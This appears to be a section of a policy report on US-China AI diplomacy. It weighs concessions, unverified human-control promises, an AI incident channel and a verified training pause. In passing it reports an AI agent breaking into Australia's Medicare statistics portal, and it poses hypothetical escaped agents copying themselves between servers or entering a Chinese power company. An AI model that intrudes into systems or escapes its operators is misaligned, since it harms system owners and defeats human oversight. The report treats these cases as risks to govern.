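Jonathan Mercer reached a related conclusion in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), a study of crises among the European powers before the First World War. He drew on a finding from psychology that people tend to explain behavior they dislike by character and behavior they like by circumstances. A state is pleased when an adversary backs down, so it attributes the retreat to the situation and still expects resistance next time. When an ally backs down, the state is disappointed and more likely to decide that the ally lacks resolve. On this theory, an American concession to China could damage the United States' reputation for resolve more in Japan than in China.

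Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo challenged this research in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They pointed out that governments consider an opponent's reputation when deciding whether to start a crisis, so studies of crises that have already begun will miss much of the effect. They instead used statistics on military disputes and found that countries that had backed down before were more likely to face new challenges. This is probably the best evidence for the first part of the appeasement argument, although statistics can't fully separate a reputation for weakness from weakness itself.

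All three studies are about military confrontations, which test resolve more severely than a negotiated trade does, but they still help in choosing between concessions. If rivals judge credibility by power, as Press's theory holds, a concession that adds to China's power, such as selling it chips, is harmful even when the act of conceding isn't. Tariff cuts are less risky under both theories, especially if Washington gets something visible in return.

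### The case for conceding first

The American psychologist Charles Osgood argued in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) that one side can sometimes break a deadlock by making small concessions before the other has agreed to anything. He called the method GRIT, for "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction". It works as follows:

1. The government announces a small step in advance, explains that its purpose is to reduce tension, and invites the rival to respond in some way of its own choosing.
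2. It takes the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything, and in a way that the rival can check.
3. It continues with other small steps for a while, even if the response is slow.
4. If the rival reciprocates, it takes larger steps. If the rival exploits the situation, it resists firmly and then returns to the method.

No step may be large enough to impair the government's ability to defend itself or retaliate.

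President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States wouldn't test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others didn't. The Soviet Union published his speech, and Khrushchev said that he would stop making strategic bombers. The hotline agreement and the partial test ban followed within two months. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who called this the "Kennedy experiment", noted that the bombers were probably due to be phased out anyway. The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both leaders eight months earlier, so the method wasn't the only reason for these steps.

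The United States could apply Osgood's approach to AI by first publishing methods for controlling AI agents, then inviting Chinese scientists to observe a safety test, and later delaying one training run by a month. Selling hundreds of thousands of chips would violate Osgood's rule about retaliation. The approach's main weakness is that a step small enough to be safe may also be small enough for Beijing to dismiss as propaganda.

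A leading country may have a stronger reason to move first, which is to keep frightened rivals from attacking it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it easily could. They argue that this wouldn't be an "undue concession" because the United States would benefit, since a preventive war with a major power would be terrible even if the United States won.

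The difficulty is that a government's behavior today may reveal little about what it will do once AI has made it far more powerful. A new president could also want different things. Patell and Guest find that an expensive gesture is poor evidence in this case, because an aggressive government has even more reason than a peaceful one to pay for it and avoid an attack. What helps is something the government would lose by breaking its word. In their model, if V is what an aggressive government would gain from using its advantage and m is what it would forfeit, it keeps its promise only when

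m ≥ V.

If V is 500, a forfeit of 100 would not restrain a state. The forfeit may also need to grow over time, because a sum that seems enormous now could be trivial to a country made rich by AI.

One of Patell and Guest's ideas is to place many American AI chips in a country where Washington has little control. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. An aggressive United States might try to retake the chips by force, but it would have to do so while attacking its rival. They admit that Washington is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today. They are more optimistic about lesser measures, such as requiring consultation with Congress before a first strike, because China isn't certain that AI will bring dominance or that the United States would abuse it. Modest reassurance might therefore be enough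 to prevent an attack.

Patell and Guest also warn that a country's ability to make binding commitments can help adversaries coerce it. For example, if Washington could prove that it had disabled its AI cyber weapons, Beijing could demand that it do so during a crisis over Taiwan. The demand would make less sense if Washington had no way to prove that it had complied. Patell and Guest therefore suggest developing commitment methods for reasonable demands, such as respect for other countries' sovereignty, rather than methods that would work for any demand.

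### Costs that are easy to miss

Negotiating gives a rival some legitimacy. If Washington settles rules for AI with Beijing at a summit, it treats China as one of two countries entitled to write them, and Beijing may value that status more than any particular clause. The summit could also make Washington look indifferent to how China uses AI for surveillance and censorship. If Beijing discusses a slowdown, it likewise gives some legitimacy to an idea it has publicly rejected.

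Allies can lose trust in Washington whether it loosens its export controls or tightens them. The Dutch and Japanese governments have restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China, largely at Washington's request. If the United States then sold China advanced chips for its own benefit, they could reasonably ask why their companies should keep losing business. Their cooperation matters greatly because China depends on American and allied technology to make advanced AI chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). The November rule puts pressure on other partners by threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under the export control system. One of the five countries it names, Thailand, is a treaty ally. Consulting these governments before making an offer to Beijing would slow the talks,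 but repairing the relationships later would probably be harder.

Talks can also delay policy at home. By January 10, 2027, Washington will have suspended the Affiliates Rule for 14 months after applying it for six weeks. Lawmakers might also put off safety rules for American labs in the hope of an agreement that would bind Chinese labs too. If a president seems too generous, however, Congress may try to limit what he can offer. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require licenses for certain chip exports, as Roll Call (2026) reports. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post saying that the bill would handicap Trump's bargaining with China. He had a point, but a limit set by Congress can also strengthen a negotiator, who can truthfully say that some demands are impossible to meet.

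Finally, a dialogue can gradually turn into an obligation. China's foreign ministry condemned the November rule as a violation of the two countries' "common understandings", although Greer had explicitly kept chip controls out of the September talks. Similarly, each time a government renews a temporary suspension, the other side comes to expect another renewal and to treat a lapse as an attack. Negotiators can reduce the risk by recording what they have not promised and by giving each suspension an expiry date, as both governments did in November.

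### Conceding too little

A government set on giving up as little as possible can lose an agreement that would have made it safer. Suppose that China is 80 percent likely to keep the limit in the earlier example. Signing is then worth 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 to Washington before any concessions, compared with 50 for no deal, so Washington could give up anything worth less than 18 points and still come out ahead. If Beijing values the limit at 55 and a race at 60, it will refuse unless it also gets something worth more than 5 points to it. If Washington offers nothing, it avoids a small concession but loses a gain of up to 18 points.

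Late delivery can also do harm. In 1994 Washington promised North Korea two reactors, with a target date of 2003, but builders didn't pour the first concrete until August 2002. Shipments of fuel oil were often late too, partly because Congress was slow to fund them. These delays gave North Korea a grievance and left it with less to lose when the agreement collapsed, though prompt deliveries might not have saved the agreement, given North Korea's secret uranium work.

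The ideal concession helps the rival much more than it hurts the country making it. An assurance that the United States won't use AI to overthrow the Communist Party might qualify, if Beijing believed it and Washington had no such plan anyway. Chips are a much worse concession if their value to Beijing comes mostly from closing the American lead, because the more they help China, the more they hurt the United States.

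## The tests applied to three arrangements

Washington and Beijing have promised to keep humans in control of some military decisions, and they have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Researchers have proposed that the two countries go much further and halt frontier AI development under inspection. These three arrangements would require very different sacrifices and have different weaknesses.

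### Promises to keep humans in control

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. China's official summary of the meeting includes the same point. Neither government has explained how it keeps this promise.

The evidence for a wider promise is mostly American. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, Lawder and Chiacu report, he also said the promise covered "major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. These are different promises, because a ship's gun that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would break the first but probably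 not the others.

China's published account contains none of the three. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which carries the report by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is a general aim attributed to Xi alone, not an agreed rule about weapons. The same report lists an action plan for the relationship that the two sides agreed on, so Beijing could have listed a military rule too.

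Trump told NBC that he and Xi favored "minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The safest reading is that both governments have confirmed the principle of human control, but only Washington has confirmed that it applies to military decisions in general. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) notes that after the Beijing summit in May, the White House similarly claimed shared positions on Iran's and North Korea's nuclear weapons that Chinese statements did not affirm.

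The Lima promise fails several of the tests, but this hardly matters because the United States gave up nothing by making it. Outsiders can't inspect the software in a nuclear command system, so neither side would see a violation in time. Neither side has named a penalty, and Biden left office two months later. But the United States had already decided, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human in the loop because it considered the alternative dangerous to itself. If China secretly automated its launches, the United States would be no worse off than if Biden and Xi had never discussed the subject, so the break-even probability is about zero.

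The benefit is small for the same reason. The statement may help officers in either country argue against automation, and diplomats can build on it.

The Shenzhen understanding could do more harm if the United States acted on it. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which allows weapons that fire by themselves, such as the Phalanx guns that protect warships from missiles. If the navy took "any military decisions" literally and switched those guns to manual control, while China left its own defenses automatic, American ships would be more vulnerable in a war over Taiwan than if the presidents had agreed on nothing. The narrower wording, about major operations, would be much less risky for the United States, because its commanders already make those decisions.

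A less obvious danger is false confidence, because an unverified promise of human control can make an accident look like an act of war. In 2024, Lawfare described a scenario in which an American autonomous system malfunctions in the South China Sea and the US military wants to tell China that the system's actions are unintended. Chinese officers would find this harder to believe if Washington had promised that a human is always involved. Likewise, if China had made the same promise, an American captain under attack from malfunctioning Chinese drones might conclude that someone in Beijing had ordered the attack.

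A government could also keep the promise without exercising much judgment. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if a nuclear attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision, with little information and very little time. An officer who approves a hundred targets a minute from an AI's list also counts as involved.

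Washington should keep the nuclear promise and shouldn't change any military plans because of the Shenzhen one. Udinmwen describes the Shenzhen promise as an agreement that AI shouldn't launch major strikes on its own, and its wording probably doesn't support a stronger reading. It would deserve more weight if Beijing published the same words, the two sides defined a "major" action, and their officers explained to each other who has to authorize what. Even then, neither side could check the other's software. Trump and Xi could settle the wording as early as mid-December, when they are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

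### The dialogue and the incident channel

Beijing was the first to announce an AI dialogue. After the May summit, its foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed to start one. The White House had not formally announced anything at the time, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The first session took place in September as part of the trade talks, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In meetings with Vice Premier He Lifeng that weekend, Bessent proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other about AI incidents that could affect national security.

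Both governments published the results after Xi's state visit to Washington later that month. The quotations in the table come from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | White House, September 25 | Chinese government, September 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of "SI" | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of "AI" |
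| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two versions are close. Xi's remarks during the visit mentioned only continuing the dialogue, but his government then confirmed the channel in writing, so it would have trouble later denying that it had agreed to one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese version keeps the usual term. The difference is probably harmless, since Trump uses the new name for all AI. But most people use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting a break-in by an ordinary coding agent could say that it wasn't an "SI incident".

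Bessent expects the dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary doesn't include that subject.

It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. As of November 17, EconoTimes reports, the governments hadn't announced a separate date for it. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, and both may count that conversation as the next exchange. But the accounts of the summit describe no meeting of technical officials. They also mention no progress on the channel, which still lacked three basic things:

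- a threshold for deciding which incidents to report
- people to send and receive the reports
- any duties after a report, such as sharing records or shutting a model down

An OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal shows why the threshold for a call matters. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, a threshold based on damage might not require a call, but one based on unauthorized entry into a government system would. Beijing would probably want the second threshold in that case, but might change its position if a Chinese agent broke into an American government system.

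### What happened to earlier hotlines

US-China hotlines have a poor record, and the equipment was rarely the problem. The two presidents got a direct line in 1998. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin waited a week to speak to President Clinton. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, the US embassy spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. The two militaries opened a Defense Telephone Link in 2008. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from the American defense secretary. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, complained that such calls had rung for hours in an empty room.

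Chinese officials are reluctant to speak in a crisis before the top leaders settle on a position. Many also suspect that safety channels encourage American forces to take more risks near China, as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver. An AI channel would face both problems.

China has been more responsive when it was afraid. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders expected an American attack. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, who took the call, and Milley told him that no attack was coming. A warning about an escaped American model would resemble that call more than the one about the balloon, because China would badly want the information. The channel may therefore work better for American incidents than for Chinese ones, because Beijing would have to admit to its own.

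Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, prefer a different model, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which naval and air officers from both countries meet to discuss safety at sea. They think such dialogues survive when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. In their version for AI, the two countries would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. But the maritime talks are a mixed precedent. China canceled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they didn't resume until April 2024. An AI dialogue could be canceled in the same way just when the two countries needed it.

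*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* names four gaps in the existing lines: speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. Expertise may be the easiest to overlook. A duty officer who answers within a minute is not much help if they can't tell the caller how to block an agent that is copying itself between servers.

### Would the channel help in a crisis?

A call is useful only if the other side believes it. Suppose that an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company, and that officials in Beijing initially put the chance of a deliberate attack at 40 percent. They expect Washington to call and say it was an accident in 95 percent of real accidents, but also in 60 percent of attacks, as a cover story. By Bayes' rule, the call lowers the chance of an attack to

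(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 0.30.

Suppose Washington also hands over the agent's records and shows that it has shut the agent down. If it would take both steps after 70 percent of accidents but only 10 percent of attacks, the chance that this was an attack falls to 9 percent. The two governments have left open what each must do after an alert, and those duties could therefore matter more than the alert itself.

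Silence is a bigger danger. With the first set of figures, if no call comes, Beijing should raise its estimate to

(0.4 × 0.4) / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.84.

But the American company may not have noticed that its agent had escaped. If Washington would fail to call after half of all accidents, for this or any other reason, the correct estimate is only 35 percent. A channel that people expect to work can make an unnoticed accident look like an attack. The remedy is to let the victim, China, call and ask, and to require Washington to investigate within hours.

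The channel does fairly well on most of the other tests because it requires so little. Without it, officials would have to improvise through embassies and the old hotlines, so even an unreliable channel is slightly better than none. Neither side gives up any capability, and Washington kept chip controls out of the talks. Setting up the channel reveals almost nothing, although each report would reveal something about a model and its weaknesses. Washington would probably report more than Beijing, because American companies already disclose many of their incidents. A side that withholds a report faces no penalty, and the other side has no good way to prove that it did.

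Support from the two countries' leaders is less certain. Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) reports that before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Within days of agreeing to the dialogue, he said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. By November he wanted minimum guardrails. Beijing says it is willing to continue the dialogue, but its foreign ministry also says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

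George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that the notification mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow", as ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports. Jeffrey Prescott was much harsher, arguing on the Carnegie Endowment's blog that Washington, Beijing and the AI industry had chosen "ceremony over action". Compared with what the Center for American Progress proposed before the summit, the governments delivered an emergency channel and more meetings, but did not define a genuine security threat or set up a working group on pacing. That is still more than came out of the Geneva talks of May 2024, which ended without decisions, deliverables or a joint statement, as China-US Focus (2024) notes.

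MacCarthy and Schonander think the modesty is an advantage, and want both countries to send senior officials and technical experts. Singer would start with how to test models for extreme risks. He suggests the two sides compare how they organize red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave, without revealing the prompts that extract sensitive information or the biological knowledge behind the tests. He also wants AI companies to advise on what the government can safely share.

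The channel is worth having, but neither government should rely on it yet. It would be much more useful if they named a technical office on each side that answers at all hours, wrote down five or six kinds of incident that always require a call, and rehearsed with invented incidents every few months. They could also promise in advance to keep it open during disputes over Taiwan or trade. Beijing might break that promise, but it would have to do so deliberately. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. The same exercises could test both the AI channel and the military one.

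### A verified pause

The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, which appeared earlier as an example of enforcement, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This research group in Berkeley believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. It published the draft in November 2025, with these main terms:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, or use more than 10^23 to train an existing model further.
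- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations are legal, but inspectors monitor them.
- Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster must register them and keep them in monitored facilities.
- Governments outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

People could keep using existing AI applications. The treaty would run indefinitely, with the reviews, notice period and escalating penalties described earlier.

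Plan A, which the AI Futures Project released in 2026, would let researchers publish their algorithms. It relies on keeping dangerous knowledge away from large numbers of unmonitored chips, rather than on keeping that knowledge from spreading, as MIRI tries to do.

The MIRI treaty has the most trouble with the first test, the comparison with no deal. To someone who shares MIRI's fears, a race and being cheated are both almost worthless, because either way somebody builds the AI that kills everyone. If those outcomes are worth 5 and 4 points and a treaty that both sides keep is worth 80, the break-even probability of compliance is 1/76, or about 1 percent. For a government that thinks a race would probably go well, the treaty is a huge sacrifice, and even certain compliance may not justify it. The two presidents appear closer to the second view. Trump has said he won't accept strong controls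 on AI. Xi asks for human control, but his government rejects calls to slow development. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't yet exist.

Opponents would say political will isn't the only obstacle. Dodge and Hochberg expect Beijing to sign such a treaty and then cheat, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect voluntary pauses to fail without a threat of force. MIRI's best answer is that its treaty relies on chip tracking, inspections, informants and intelligence gathering rather than goodwill. The treaty's enforcement is less convincing, at least against the two powers that would lead the system.

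The low ceiling seems at first to make cheating hard to detect. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 29,000 chip-days. A cheater could finish it in 100 days with 290 H100s, which use about 0.3 megawatts, far too little for satellites to notice. Parshall estimates that one or two hidden sites with 16 chips each could do it in two years.

But Nitze's test is about significant violations, and a run slightly above 10^24 would probably not be one. The low ceiling provides a safety margin, because a cheater would have to exceed it many times over to get a dangerous result. A run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would need 100 times as many chips, so inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding them, though they could still miss them if a government was hiding them. The margin shrinks as algorithms improve, so MIRI also wants to ban research into better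 algorithms. That ban would be the hardest part of the treaty to check and would intrude most on people's lives.

Plan A avoids most of that intrusion, so its hardest test is how long it can last. If everyone can read the latest algorithms, a capability that requires a giant data center this year may fit in an ordinary office building a few years later. Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs made this problem look more urgent, though Vladimir Nesov's estimate for the strongest models suggests that Plan A would have some time. The chips that accumulate in the meantime would make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous.

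Publishing algorithms would leave inspectors fewer secrets to take from a data center, so the two governments might accept closer inspections. It would also make it harder for either government to gain a hidden lead from a new idea, which should reduce worries about relative gains. But terrorists and third countries could read the published algorithms too.

Both proposals would require the United States to give up more than China, because American companies have more chips to put under inspection and a lead to lose. Beijing would object that foreign inspectors would enter Chinese chip factories and that a halt might leave it permanently second. It would probably ask for something in return, most likely looser export controls. Singer argues that Washington should reject any exchange of chips for safety. His objection is strong when China promises only to be more careful, but weaker if every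 delivered chip goes into a data center with American inspectors. Even then, China would keep the chips if it expelled the inspectors.

Neither government should sign a pause now on the assumption that it can verify the terms. They could prepare for one by declaring their large data centers, tracing chips already sold, and testing inspection equipment at a site each side chooses. A frightening accident could change their view of the race within weeks, while the equipment would take months or years to build. If the equipment already existed by then, a pause might be feasible in time to matter.

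### When passing one test means failing another

An adviser can't improve an arrangement on every test at once. Stronger inspection makes cheating less attractive, but it also makes a government less willing to sign, because inspectors reveal secrets and use up resources. In Gan's example, these two pressures leave a pause with support for only 18.9 months. If negotiators weaken inspections, more governments will sign, but the agreement will be less reliable.

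Vague wording has a similar effect. "Human involvement" and "AI incidents" were easy to agree on because each government could interpret them as it liked. Exact definitions would have made violations easier to recognize, but might have prevented the agreement. It makes sense to agree first and define the terms soon afterwards for a channel that restricts nothing. For a ceiling on training, the terms should be defined first. Otherwise one side would be giving up its lead while the other could still argue about what counted.

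The tests also conflict over how long a pause should last. A short pause needs less monitoring and gives a cheater less time to catch up, but it may end before researchers have made AI any safer. A longer pause gives researchers more time but requires inspections that probably don't exist yet. Someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone will accept the risk of a longer pause, while someone who mainly fears a Chinese lead will not, even if they agree on how good the inspectors are.

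The table gives the verdicts from Washington's point of view. Beijing's would differ most on equality and concessions.

| Test | Human-control promises | Dialogue and incident channel | Verified pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than no deal? | Barely | Slightly | Depends on how dangerous a race is |
| Will China comply? | Probably on nuclear launches, unclear on other weapons | Probably in calm periods, doubtful in a crisis | Unlikely without close inspection |
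| Can anyone check the limit? | No | It sets no limit | Chips yes, research poorly |
| Would cheating show in time? | No | Often not | Probably at very large sites |
| What follows a violation? | Nothing agreed | Nothing agreed | Sanctions or disruption, hard to use on a great power |
| How long can it hold? | While both leaders want it | Until a serious political dispute | Perhaps a year or two without new terms |
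| Equal terms? | On paper | On paper, but Washington would report more | Same ceiling, larger American sacrifice |
| What did Washington concede? | Nothing visible | No chips | Nothing yet, but the price could be high |
| Verdict | Keep the nuclear promise, don't rely on the wider one | Accept it and define the terms | Build the means of verification first |
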